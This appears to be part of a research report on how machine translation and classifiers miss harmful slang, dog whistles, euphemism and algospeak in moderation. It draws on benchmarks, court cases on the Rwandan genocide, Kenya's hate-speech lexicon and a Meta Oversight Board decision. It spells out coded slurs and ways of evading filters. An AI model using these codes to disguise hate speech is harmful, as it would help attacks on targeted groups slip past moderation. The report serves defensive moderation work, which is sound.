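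The researchers found slang or newly coined words in 619 of 1,183 longer posts. They listed acceptable translations for each term, and a program checked whether the system's output contained something close to one of them. A post with two slang terms, one of them translated acceptably, scores 0.5. The slang success rate is the average of these scores over all 619 posts and, here, over the five languages. The quality score in the table comes from XCOMET, a program trained to imitate human ratings of whole translations.

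| System | Overall quality | Slang success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3 | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1 | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 64.9% |
| Google Translate | 81.9 | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-MT-7B | 83.7 | 51.6% |
| NLLB-3.3B | 65.5 | 23.5% |

GPT-4o has the highest overall quality but scores about 13 points lower than GPT-5 on slang. A platform that compared the two only on overall quality would see almost no difference. Google Translate, a dedicated translation service, got nearly half of the slang wrong by this measure.

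GPT-5's lead may be overstated because GPT-5 also identified the slang terms and suggested most of the accepted translations. Human reviewers removed bad suggestions, but the lists of accepted translations could still favour GPT-5's wording. The measure can also count a good translation as a failure if it isn't on the list.

Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that some texts contained slang. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 64.9% to 67.1%, so the model could translate a few terms that it had mistranslated without the hint. The benchmark also includes 1,000 short, emotional comments for each language. GPT-4o rated how well the translations kept the comments' tone, scoring GPT-5 at 3.69, Google Translate at 3.17 and NLLB at 2.13. Like *SlangDIT*, this benchmark excludes hate speech, along with violent, sexual and political posts.

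### Harmful buzzwords in CIBuzzBench

*CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords with an explanation of each, and labels 427 of them harmful because people commonly use them to attack a person, group or identity. GPT-5.5 drafted the English explanations and labels, and graduate students checked them.

The researchers asked six language models to explain each Chinese term in English, choose its English equivalent from four options, and classify it as harmful or not. These tasks show whether a model can identify the meaning that a good translation would have to convey. They don't test translate-then-classify, because the models were given each term without a surrounding post.

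One of the terms is "4000+", which sounds in Chinese like a curse wishing death on someone's whole family. (The section on algospeak covers disguises based on sound.) A literal translation leaves a number, which an English reader would probably take for a quantity or a price. GPT-5.5 explained the curse correctly in the first task, but then chose "four thousand plus" as the English equivalent and labelled the term non-harmful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose the number, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the vaguer "curse word". Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max labelled the term harmful.

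The paper gives F1 scores for the harm task but not recall, the figure that matters most for missed harm. Recall can be calculated, because the paper also gives the number of harmful and harmless terms. Suppose a model flags t harmful terms and f harmless ones. Then

F1 for harmful terms = 2t / (t + f + 427)

F1 for harmless terms = 2(2,574 − f) / (5,575 − t − f).

For Gemini with English instructions, the two scores are 0.662 and 0.947. Solving the equations gives t = 268 and f = 115, so Gemini flagged 268 of the 427 harmful terms (63%), and 268 of its 383 flags were correct (70%). The same calculation gives the last two columns for the other models.

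| Model | Explanation, rated by people (0–5) | Choosing the equivalent (F1) | Harmful terms (F1) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.10 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.23 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 74% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.11 | 79.7 | 58.9 | 69% | 51% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.50 | 82.4 | 53.9 | 43% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.02 | 82.3 | 52.9 | 48% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.09 | 79.9 | 49.5 | 44% | 57% |

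Gemini had the best F1, but GPT-5.5 missed the fewest harmful terms, 111 compared with Gemini's 159. About half of GPT-5.5's flags were false alarms. Qwen, GLM and Claude each missed more than half of the harmful terms.

Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the labellers required an attack on a person, group or identity, while the models were told to include any "otherwise unsafe usage". People also disagreed about the labels. When three people relabelled 400 terms, their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

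When the models chose a wrong English equivalent, it was usually either the literal one or an expression with a similar purpose but a different meaning. All six models translated 入典, which describes something absurd or funny enough to become a classic, as "enter canon". Four took "diy" to mean "do it yourself" and missed its use as a euphemism for masturbation. Instructions in Chinese reduced the share of errors that were literal, but raised the average F1 for harmful terms only from 57.0 to 58.8.

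The models misjudged harm most often on sound-based puns and on terms that use metaphor, irony or euphemism. Understanding a term did not reliably lead a model to judge its harm correctly. On a smaller test set, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the score for GPT-5.5's explanations from 3.13 to 4.02 out of 5, but its F1 averaged over harmful and harmless terms rose only from 78.8 to 79.8. A platform that asks a model to explain a term but ignores the explanation when deciding whether the term is harmful could therefore still miss "4000+".

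### Jargon on cybercrime forums

*Lost in Translation: Analyzing Non-English Cybercrime Forums* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested machine translation of criminals' jargon on real posts from underground forums, 400 in each of five languages (Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese). GPT-4, Google Translate, DeepL and an open model from Mistral translated the posts, though DeepL did not support Vietnamese. For each language, a native speaker with expertise in cybercrime ranked the translations without knowing which system had produced them.

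GPT-4 performed best and was particularly good with abbreviations, technical keywords and misspellings. Mistral's model sometimes cut posts short or added material. None of the four models handled slang consistently, and all had trouble with badly written posts.

Even so, translation had almost no effect on the next step, identifying the type of crime. The researchers trained one set of classifiers for this task on the original posts and another on GPT-4's translations.

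| Task | F1, original language | F1, GPT-4 translation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime, Spanish posts | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type of crime, German posts | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Posts with malicious links or files, five languages | 0.89 | 0.88 |

A researcher who labelled 300 translated posts from each of the two languages agreed with the native-speaking labellers 93% of the time. They usually disagreed because the writer's intentions were unclear. For example, a request for help with a hacking tool could be preparation for a crime or an innocent technical question.

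This is good evidence that translation can work for identifying a post's subject. Someone who wants to buy malware will usually mention software, accounts or payments too, so the classifier can succeed without the slang. It was also trained on translated posts, an advantage that a hate speech classifier trained on posts written in English lacks. Most of the German posts had the same label, which made high scores easier to reach.

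For the malicious-content task, an antivirus service determined the correct answer by checking links and files, not by interpreting what people had written. Short hateful comments are a much harder case because the slang may be the only sign of harm, so the results don't justify the same confidence in translating them.

### Dialect, mixed languages and informal script

In the "Monkey" post from Facebook's leaked document, the translator probably treated Hokkien as Mandarin. In Mandarin the four characters, 猴里屎也, separately mean "monkey", "inside", "excrement" and "also", and only "monkey" appeared in the English translation. A translator that handled Hokkien perfectly in its usual spelling might still have failed, because informal writers don't all choose the same characters.

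Spelling matters because translators and classifiers split words into fragments, usually based on which letter sequences are common in the training data. Shahid and colleagues give the example of #TupataneTuesday, a hashtag people used to organise protests in Kenya. The Swahili part consists of *tu-* (we), *-pat-* (meet) and *-ane* (each other), so the hashtag means "let's meet on Tuesday". A program that split it after *tupa*, Swahili for "throw", would start from the wrong word. English words have fewer parts of this kind, so splitting by frequency works better in English.

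Informal spelling can also hide a difference that standard spelling shows. In Tamil, *amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", but people write *aammaa* for either. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that programs that standardise spelling often confuse the two, and so fail to flag insults about someone's mother. Classifying the original text without translating it has the same problem.

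The same word can also mean different things in different dialects. One interviewee said that *mathikkalla* means "I could not recognize you" in his region but "to neglect someone" elsewhere. A translator that has no information about where the writer comes from may have no way to choose between these meanings.

#### Maghrebi Arabic

Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and neighbouring areas, has about 88 million speakers and has been influenced by French, Spanish and Italian. Five of the specialists Shahid and colleagues interviewed worked on Arabic. One of the three researchers, Mona Elswah, is at the Center for Democracy & Technology.

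An industry employee said that their company had so little Maghrebi data that it used an old Arabic dictionary. An old dictionary is unlikely to contain current North African slang. Researchers reported that language identification tools confuse Arabic with Farsi and Urdu, which use similar scripts. Someone who had worked at Meta and OpenAI recalled that one social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, too few to understand the context in every country.

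Unfamiliarity with everyday Arabic can cause false alarms too. Another industry employee said that models learn to associate "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") with terrorism from Western news, although people also use it to express ordinary joy or sorrow.

These interviews show how errors arise, but not how often Maghrebi posts lose their meaning in translation. The Levantine Arabic figures in the previous section are little help here because Levantine differs considerably from Maghrebi. The 2026 test of multilingual idioms treats Moroccan, Egyptian, Syrian and Emirati Arabic separately, which is more informative than a single score for "Arabic".

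#### Posts that never reach the translator

Some posts go wrong before translation starts. Shahid and colleagues found that data collection tools often label a post as English because it uses the Latin alphabet, even if the writer has spelled another language in Latin letters or mixed it with English. If a moderation system makes the same mistake, it sends the post straight to the English classifier, which then receives Tamil insults in Latin letters as strings of unknown fragments. (A later section covers an experiment on the effect of script in Urdu.)

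Posts that mix languages cause trouble even when a program detects that they aren't entirely English. Tamil researchers said that tools often fail to distinguish Tamil-English from Kannada-English or Telugu-English, because the three Indian languages share many word roots. Human review can fail similarly. One company assigned posts in Swahili dialects to Kenyan moderators who did not understand those dialects.

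Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, would be especially easy to misroute. It mixes English with words from Hokkien, Malay and other languages, so a program would probably label it as English. An English classifier could then miss a borrowed insult even though nothing had been mistranslated.

### What larger models have improved

Larger models translate more slang correctly. Among the Qwen3 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the slang success rate rose from 34.9% for the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to 52.0% with 8 billion and 61.0% with 235 billion. Training also matters, as a newer version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.3%, about 6 points more than the older version.

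Recognition of harmful slang improves more slowly with model size. In *CIBuzzBench*, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 25.9 for harmful terms, and one with 14 billion had 37.5. A program that labelled every term harmful would score 24.9, barely below the smaller model. Qwen3.7-Max reached 53.9 but still missed 242 of the 427 harmful terms. The interviews include no comparable measurements by model size for dialect and mixed-language posts, though several specialists said that large multilingual models still perform poorly on them.

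Progress is also hard to see with the usual measures of translation quality. Developers often choose between translations or select training data using quality estimation, in which a program scores a translation by comparing it with the source text. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested 11 such programs and 10 language models on English sentences with idioms, each translated both literally and idiomatically into one of nine languages. For "once in a blue moon", for example, the literal French translation mentioned a blue moon, while the idiomatic one used the French equivalent, *tous les 36 du mois*.

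Most of the systems gave higher scores to the literal translations. Only the two larger versions of the program MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma-4-31B consistently scored the idiomatic ones higher. The test used translations out of English, but Yang and colleagues also found that automatic scores were a poor guide to how well idioms were translated from Chinese into English. A developer who relied on such scores could choose the translator that takes more idioms literally.

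## Euphemism and dog whistles: when an accurate translation still reads as harmless

Some posts look harmless in English even though the translator made no mistake. The French word *Suédois* means "Swedes", and that is the right translation in almost every post that contains it. On some French forums, people also use the word sarcastically for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. A dictionary doesn't help with this meaning, which depends on what the writer and some of the readers already know.

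A better translator would still write "Swedes". Writing "North Africans" instead would mistranslate posts about Sweden and hide that the author chose a word they could later explain away. In the substitution test described earlier, the classifier misses posts of this kind even after a careful human translation, and flags them only when somebody adds a gloss.

### How a dog whistle works

A dog whistle reads as innocent to most people but carries a second message for an in-group. The linguists Henderson and McCready published an influential account of how this works in 2018. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment."

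A speaker who uses "cosmopolitan" as a dog whistle conveys both a message, which is what the words ordinarily mean, and a persona, the kind of person who talks like this. Most listeners hear only the message, a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people. Listeners in the in-group also recognise the persona, and infer from the two that "cosmopolitan" means "Jewish". If anyone objects, the speaker can insist on the literal meaning, and nothing in the sentence proves otherwise.

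A translator conveys the message, but clues to the writer's persona often lie in forum spelling, stock phrases or the choice of one synonym over another, and translation tends to standardize these. A reader of the English may have fewer clues than an outsider who reads the original and notices only that the wording is odd.

Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. Type I signals who the speaker is and leaves the message unchanged, while Type II also changes what the message implies. Mendelsohn and colleagues put symbols, names that in-group members use for themselves, and references that only insiders understand under Type I. Their Type II covers coded names for concepts, such as "law and order" as the name of a policy, and substitute names for groups. A translation that loses a Type I signal hides the poster's allegiance, but the post may break no rule. Losing a Type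 II expression can hide the target of an attack.

Some substitutes for a group's name are easier to recognise in translation than others. Some rely on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, and others on a well-known person, such as the financier George Soros, whose name can stand for Jewish people. English readers may recognise either kind if they know the same stereotype or conspiracy theory. But some substitutes are arbitrary, like the words that white supremacists on the forum 4chan invented to replace slurs in a campaign called Operation Google. Even a suspicious reader has no stereotype or conspiracy theory to help them work out what these words mean.

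The philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes overt dog whistles, which carry a second message that the in-group consciously recognises, from covert ones, which influence people without their noticing. A covert dog whistle might, for instance, bring racial resentment into a judgment about crime. Saul also separates intentional dog whistles from unintentional ones, which occur when somebody repeats the expression without meaning to send the second message.

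A standard example of the covert kind is a television advertisement from George Bush's 1988 presidential campaign about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on furlough. Critics soon called the advertisement racist, and Horton's name stopped working as a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues found signs of this in speeches to the US Congress. Members who mentioned Horton in 1988 were on average extremely conservative, but the average soon became more liberal, presumably because people had begun to cite the advertisement as an example of racism.

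Covert dog whistles are hard to fit into the definition of flattening, which relies on informed readers seeing the harm in the original. Researchers can ask people who know the code to judge an overt dog whistle. But a covert one works best on people who see nothing wrong with it, so most native speakers might label the original harmless, and the translation would then appear to have lost nothing. Unintentional use is a different problem, because two people can write the same words when only one of them intends an attack.

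### Euphemism, irony and private code

Dog whistles overlap with several other ways of saying something indirectly. What separates them is mainly who is supposed to understand.

| Kind | Who is supposed to understand | Example | Risk in a literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog whistle | An in-group, while others hear something innocent | "Cosmopolitan" for "Jewish" | The target disappears |
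| Euphemism | Usually everyone | "He took the woman" for rape | The act sounds mild |
| Irony | Everyone who notices that the speaker isn't serious | "Lovely neighbours", about people the writer wants gone | An insult becomes praise |
| Private code | Only people who have learned it | "KLASP", a Ku Klux Klan acronym | The reader sees a meaningless string |

The euphemism "he took the woman" comes from *Myriad meanings* (Drenk, Shenouda and colleagues, 2026), a study of testimony about the Rwandan genocide. The study defines a euphemism as a mild or indirect expression used in place of an explicit or offensive one. People use euphemisms out of shame or politeness as well as to conceal, and a survivor who uses this one isn't trying to mislead anyone. The English translation can still mislead readers, because it might suggest that the woman agreed to go.

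A moderator who sees an acronym like KLASP ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle") can at least tell that it needs explaining, whereas nothing about the word "Swedes" suggests a hidden meaning.

An expression can belong to more than one category. *Suédois* is both coded and ironic, because the joke depends on the contrast between Swedes and the people the writer means. A euphemism can also become a dog whistle when only some of the audience knows what it stands for.

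### Coded words in French, Swahili and Kinyarwanda

| Expression | Surface reading | Coded reading | What an English reader would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suédois* (French) | Swedes | People of North African or Middle Eastern descent | A remark about Sweden |
| *Madoadoa* (Swahili) | Spots | An ethnic community in Kenya's Rift Valley | A remark about stains or a pattern |
| *Gukora* (Kinyarwanda) | To work | To kill | A call to do a job |
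| *Inyenzi* (Kinyarwanda) | Cockroaches | Tutsi rebels and, by extension, Tutsi in general | Insects, or an insult with an unclear target |

#### "Swedes"

For *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 53,622 comments from a French forum and had the language model GPT-4o-mini explain each one. One commenter wrote that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". The model took this as a price comparison and suggested that "Swedes" might refer to the cost of living in Sweden. A reader who knows the code would probably see a complaint about what immigrants cost the taxpayer.

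GPT-4o-mini was given the comment in French, so translation did not cause the error. Generally poor French doesn't explain it either, since the model had the highest accuracy of those Delaval and colleagues tested, 87%. It also correctly identified that a comment about parents who "mutilate" their newborn child referred to circumcision, which the comment never named. General knowledge about newborns was enough for that inference, whereas nothing about teachers or prices connects Sweden to North Africa.

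Delaval and colleagues argue that a classifier should learn to reason from context instead of memorising names and slurs, which soon go out of date. This is a good policy for comments like the one about circumcision, but it doesn't let a classifier recover the meaning of an arbitrary substitution.

Their labelling method has the same weakness. The researchers labelled a comment non-toxic if GPT-4o-mini judged it non-toxic or gave it a low toxicity score, and this rule decided about 90% of the labels. A comment whose code the model missed could therefore become a training example of harmless speech. The rule's labels matched those of human annotators almost perfectly on a sample of 500 comments, but annotators who don't know a code would miss it too. The researchers say that a person unfamiliar with this use of *Suédois* would probably make the same mistake.

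#### "Spots"

In April 2022, four months before a general election, Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission published a list of expressions it considered coded hate speech. The commission is a state body that promotes peaceful relations between ethnic groups. The list included *madoadoa*, according to The Star's *NCIC lists sipangwingwi kama mbaya mbaya as hate speech* (2022). Shahidi News (2022) reported that people had used the word widely during the violence after the 2007 election to single out a community in the Rift Valley. That violence killed more than 1,000 people and displaced more than 600,000.

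The word *madoadoa* also has an ordinary use. Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya* gives the example of a dress with spots. If someone posts *Tuondoe madoadoa*, "Let's remove the spots" is a correct translation whether the writer is talking about laundry or wants an ethnic group expelled.

In this case, two people can write identical Swahili sentences with opposite meanings, so the original text alone contains no more information about harm than the translation. The Burmese "rainbow" post was different because its original wording showed the threat and the English didn't. Someone judging the Swahili post would need to know where and when the writer posted it, or what the writer was replying to.

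The commission's list also includes *mende*, the Swahili for "cockroaches", and the English word "fumigation", which Shahidi News said people use against non-locals in various parts of the country. "Fumigation" needs no translation, yet a classifier trained on American or British posts would most likely associate it with pest control.

Despite the shift to newer phrases, people were still using *madoadoa* in 2022. The Star's *Taming Hate Speech* (2022) described a controversy that March over its use at political rallies.

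It is less clear what the list required of anyone. The Star reported that the commission's chairman said the words were now banned at rallies, on social media and on political talk shows, but Nation explained that the lexicon is not a legal list of banned terms. NCIC's *Hatelex A Lexicon of Hate Speech Terms In Kenya* describes its purpose as helping people identify and analyse hate speech, including on social media. That use is more workable, because a ban on the word itself would also apply when someone used it to describe a spotted dress.

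#### "Work" and the Rwanda tribunal

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a United Nations court, tried people accused of leading the 1994 genocide. At its trial of media figures, a sociolinguist testified that radio broadcasts used coded words, including *gukora*, "to work", which meant to kill. "Go to work" would be an accurate translation. If most listeners understood the coded meaning, it was closer to a euphemism than to a dog whistle.

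According to *Sociolinguistic Challenges of Prosecuting Rape as Genocide at the ICTR*, more than 90% of the Rwandan witnesses at the tribunal chose to testify in Kinyarwanda, and interpreters translated their words into French and English. Drenk and colleagues searched 13,755 pages of English transcripts, covering 64 testimonies from 16 cases. They expected a lot of indirect language but found only 97 instances of coded language and 61 euphemisms.

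The trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, the former mayor of Taba commune, produced the most instances of coded language, with 19. It also produced 14 euphemisms. Across the 16 cases, expert witnesses accounted for 44 of the coded expressions and 48 of the euphemisms, often because they were explaining Rwandan usage to the court. All 48 of those euphemisms came from one expert, Alison Des Forges.

The witnesses may have used more coded language in Kinyarwanda than these low counts suggest. Drenk and colleagues point out that interpreters may have replaced coded expressions with neutral or more direct English, and the transcripts don't record the original words. Witnesses may also have avoided idioms because lawyers had prepared them to speak clearly. Labelling only the translations of social media posts can likewise miss coded language that was lost in translation.

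Courts can ask interpreters whether a translation is accurate, but a moderation system that receives only the translated text cannot. Opinio Juris' *Translation Issues at the ICTR* (2006) quotes a chamber of the tribunal that went through the references to rape in a transcript with the trial interpreters before concluding that the English was accurate.

#### "Cockroaches" and the Mugesera case

On 22 November 1992, Léon Mugesera, a member of Rwanda's hard-line Hutu party, gave a speech to about 1,000 people. He later settled in Canada, whose government tried to deport him for inciting murder, genocide and hatred. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Mugesera v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005) describes how the two sides argued over the translation and then over what the translated words meant.

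Mugesera accepted that the transcript of the recording was accurate. The government then offered a French translation by Thomas Kamanzi, and Mugesera offered one by Eugène Shimamungu. After long argument before the appeal division of Canada's immigration board, Mugesera's side accepted Kamanzi's version, but the parties still disagreed about what Mugesera had told the crowd.

| Passage in the agreed translation | Mugesera's explanation | The board's reading |
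|---|---|---|
| Certain people should be "exterminated" | The courts should impose the death penalty, which was lawful | The public should kill them |
| Supporters should give money for "cutting their necks" | They should help the government buy weapons | They should pool resources to kill opponents |
| An accomplice who enters a "cell", a small administrative district, must not "get away" | People should question him and bring him to trial | He should not get out alive |

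In the 1960s, *inyenzi* ("cockroaches") referred to armed refugees who raided Rwanda from abroad, and the name suggested creatures that infiltrate at night and hide by day. By 1992, Mugesera and many others applied it to the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The rebels called themselves *inkotanyi*, or "tough fighters", but Mugesera told his audience to say *inyenzi* instead. He also used *inyenzi* for rival political parties.

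The board noted that some 2,000 civilians, mostly Tutsi, had been massacred between October 1990 and February 1993 because others considered them accomplices of the *inyenzi*. In the board's view, both the speaker and the audience must have understood the speech in light of these killings.

Canada's Federal Court of Appeal disagreed in 2003 and set the deportation order aside. Maisonneuve (2003) reported that the court had doubted whether the speech was hate speech, partly because Mugesera mostly said "cockroaches" rather than "Tutsi". Tom Ndahiro, a Rwandan journalist and human rights commissioner, told the magazine that the word means all Tutsi and everyone knows this. The Supreme Court restored the deportation order in 2005. It held that the lower court should have respected the board's findings of fact, so it did not reinterpret the speech itself.

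The case is strong evidence that agreeing on a translation doesn't always settle what a text means. It is a weaker example of flattening, because a speech about extermination and cutting necks doesn't look harmless in any language, though an uninformed reader could miss whom the speaker wanted dead. The literal "cockroaches" at least sounds dehumanising, so it helps an English reader here more than an alternative like "tough fighters", which would sound like praise.

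The choice of translation also mattered. In *Mugesera c. Canada (Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration)* (2003), the Federal Court of Appeal noted that the board had accepted a different translation from the one used by an international commission of inquiry, whose report had influenced the case.

Other passages make sense only to readers who know Rwandan history. The board understood the speech to say that letting the Tutsi leave in 1959 had been a mistake and that the audience must throw them into the river. According to the International Crimes Database, Mugesera also allegedly referred to the Tutsi's "origins" in Ethiopia. Many Rwandans believed a colonial theory that the Tutsi had come from there and conquered the Hutu. An English reader who does not know that theory might take a mention of Ethiopia for a remark about geography.

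### The Polish "curtains" decision

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of curtains in the blue, pink and white of the transgender flag. The Polish text on it meant "New technology… Curtains that hang themselves", with "spring cleaning" and a heart above. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Its *Post in Polish targeting trans people* examines why Facebook left the post up.

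Eleven people reported the post a total of 12 times. Meta's automated systems closed ten of the reports, partly because they rated the post's severity and reach as low and partly because they grouped repeated reports. The other two, both filed under the rules on suicide and self-injury, went to human reviewers, who found no violation. Three users appealed. One appeal reached a human reviewer, who upheld the decision, and the automated systems closed the other two. Meta removed the post only after the board took up the case.

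Linguists the board consulted explained that the first phrase plays on hanging curtains and suicide by hanging, and called it "a veiled transphobic slur". The second usually means a thorough clean, but in some contexts also means getting rid of unwanted things or people. In the Rwandan testimony, an expert quoted a speaker who used a similar metaphor, talking about cleaning the dirt out of one's house.

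The pun also works in English, where "hang" has both meanings. An English reader who saw the picture and recognised the flag would have a good chance of understanding the post, so it is a poor example of translation making coded language look harmless. Moderators repeatedly failed to act on it, but the Oversight Board blamed Meta's enforcement and its guidance to reviewers, not translation.

Meta's explanation suggests that a gloss might not have helped either, because a reviewer who understood the joke could still have wrongly passed the post by following the guidelines. The company said that passing it was consistent with "a strict application of our internal guidelines", which treat an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept, not on people. Meta later reasoned that concepts can't hang themselves, so the post must refer to transgender people. The decision doesn't establish whether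 the reviewers missed the pun or understood it and thought the rules allowed it.

A list of known codes would not have caught the post either. Experts told the Oversight Board that curtains did not appear to be a recurring code for transgender people. The author seems to have made up the joke, or at least not taken it from an established vocabulary, and readers worked it out from the flag, the wording and the profile. With *Suédois*, the code is established but the clues are missing, so a system could catch one of these cases and miss the other.

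The picture also matters. A system that extracted and translated only the Polish words would produce "Curtains that hang themselves", with no sign of the target. A Polish classifier that received only the words would have the same problem.

The board asked Meta to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people even when no human figure appears. In *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, Meta committed only to assessing whether this was feasible. It warned that reviewers who treated flags as people without further clues could remove legitimate criticism of ideas.

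### What language models know about coded English

Researchers have tested whether language models recognise dog whistles, mostly in English. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 expressions, mainly from the United States, and asked GPT-3 what they meant. They tried 480 variants of the expressions with 12 prompts each, which produced 5,760 answers. Some prompts defined the term "dog whistle", some hinted at a hidden meaning by asking what the expression "secretly" means, some did both and some did neither.

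| Prompt | Answers with the right hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| No definition and no hint | 8.5% |
| Hint only | 29.6% |
| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Definition and hint | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the right meaning at least once for about 80% of the expressions. It could evidently decode many of them, but its answers seldom included the coded meaning unless the prompt told it to look for one. It was right in 56.0% of answers about expressions from mainstream politics and 29.4% of those about internet slang, and it did worst on transphobic dog whistles.

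The result without a definition or hint comes closest to ordinary moderation, where nobody knows in advance that a post contains coded language. Moderation may still be easier than the test, because a whole post gives the model more context than an isolated expression, or harder, because a post contains many more words that could have a second meaning.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Mendelsohn and colleagues replaced the names of groups in hateful English sentences with dog whistles and ran both versions through Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. The versions with dog whistles consistently scored much lower. The same kind of loss occurs when a translation contains "Swedes", but this experiment involved no translation.

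In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Kruk, Marchini and colleagues tested four newer models on whole sentences. Of the 100 sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used one of the same expressions innocently and 25 contained none of them. The models had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers did the same tasks, but chose the expressions and definitions from lists. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the people and for the two strongest models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

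| | Is a dog whistle present? | Which expression is it? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.7 | 48.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 87.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemini, no examples | 80.0 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Gemini, with examples | 88.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

The models beat people without specialist knowledge, so human reviewers may not catch what software misses. But GPT-4's scores without examples drop sharply from the first column to the last. It often flagged a sentence as problematic but identified the wrong words as the cause, sometimes because other language in the sentence was provocative. A calm sentence with one coded noun has no provocative language to suggest that something is wrong.

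Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving the models an expression and its coded meaning and asking which sentences used it that way. GPT-4 did best, and the researchers used this method to collect 16,550 examples from Reddit and congressional records. This is similar to attaching a gloss to a post, but it works only for expressions someone has already identified.

#### The IYKYK experiments

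de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied two extremist forums: Incels, where misogynistic men discuss being involuntarily celibate, and the white supremacist Stormfront. They gathered 19.4 million posts and had specialists in these groups' rhetoric decide which of 3,050 candidate words from each forum were in-group language. Seven language models then made the same judgment. The best, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront.

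Some of this difference comes from how incels build words. They reuse a few parts, such as *-cel* for a type of incel and *-maxx* for improving something, so a model can often spot a new term from its spelling. When the researchers left out words containing the most common parts, the best score for Incels dropped to 71.0.

Llama 3.3 also had to define terms that the specialists had confirmed. With only a general explanation of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it correctly defined 90.3%. Given ten posts for each Stormfront term, it correctly defined 73.5%. de Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront is harder because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which can't always be worked out from context.

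Giving the model ten posts that use a term can also mislead it. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received for this term were about actual helicopters. In another test, the model had to put whole posts into plain English. It translated "roping", forum slang for suicide, as forming romantic relationships, and "going ER", a reference to mass murder of women, as extreme emotional distress. These translations from English into English lose the posts' meaning as thoroughly as a bad translation from Burmese.

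#### Beyond English

These models are outdated, so their scores don't indicate what the best current systems can do. Newer models recognize more codes, but the problem remains, as the Chinese buzzword results in the previous section showed.

The bigger gap is in languages other than English. The glossary and *Silent Signals* are in English, and by an automatic count so are 95% of the Stormfront posts and 87% of the Incels posts. Training data with thousands of English discussions of "cosmopolitan" may contain very few explanations of *madoadoa*. de Kock and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier further on the forum posts and tested how well it identified radical content in English and French. The gains were smaller in French, as they expected from mostly English training data. The experiment tested detection of radical content in general, so it doesn't show how well the model interpreted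 French codes.

Translating an English test into other languages would not fill the gap. Delaval and colleagues criticise French benchmarks made this way because they keep American subjects, including a message to the baseball player Jose Canseco. A French translation of the dog whistle glossary would test whether a model recognises American codes in French, but would not include *Suédois*. Kruk and colleagues cite research on coded language in Chinese and Swedish, but results for one language may not hold for another, since each community invents its own codes.

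It is also unknown how much of the improvement from example posts would remain after translation. In the original language, a system can search for *madoadoa* and collect ten posts containing it. After translation, the word might appear as "spots", "stains" or "blemishes" in different posts, and searching for those words would also return English posts about laundry or skin care. The system would then have no reliable way to find the examples that made Llama's definitions much better.

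## Algospeak: spelling, sound and emoji changed to avoid filters

Algospeak is wording, spelling or emoji changed so that people can still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to detect it. People who write "unalive" instead of "kill" are usually doing this. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines it as deliberately changing the surface of a message to "keep meaning and function recoverable to addressees" while making automated detection less likely. The change can affect spelling, sound, word choice, grammar or symbols.

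Someone using algospeak on a large platform wants most people to understand it, unlike someone using a dog whistle, because every reader who fails to understand reduces the reach of the post. Fillies and colleagues use the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressees of a message and the bystanders who overhear it. With algospeak, the bystander is a program. An English-speaking reviewer who sees only a translation is in much the same position, because the translation may have lost whatever let the addressees understand the message.

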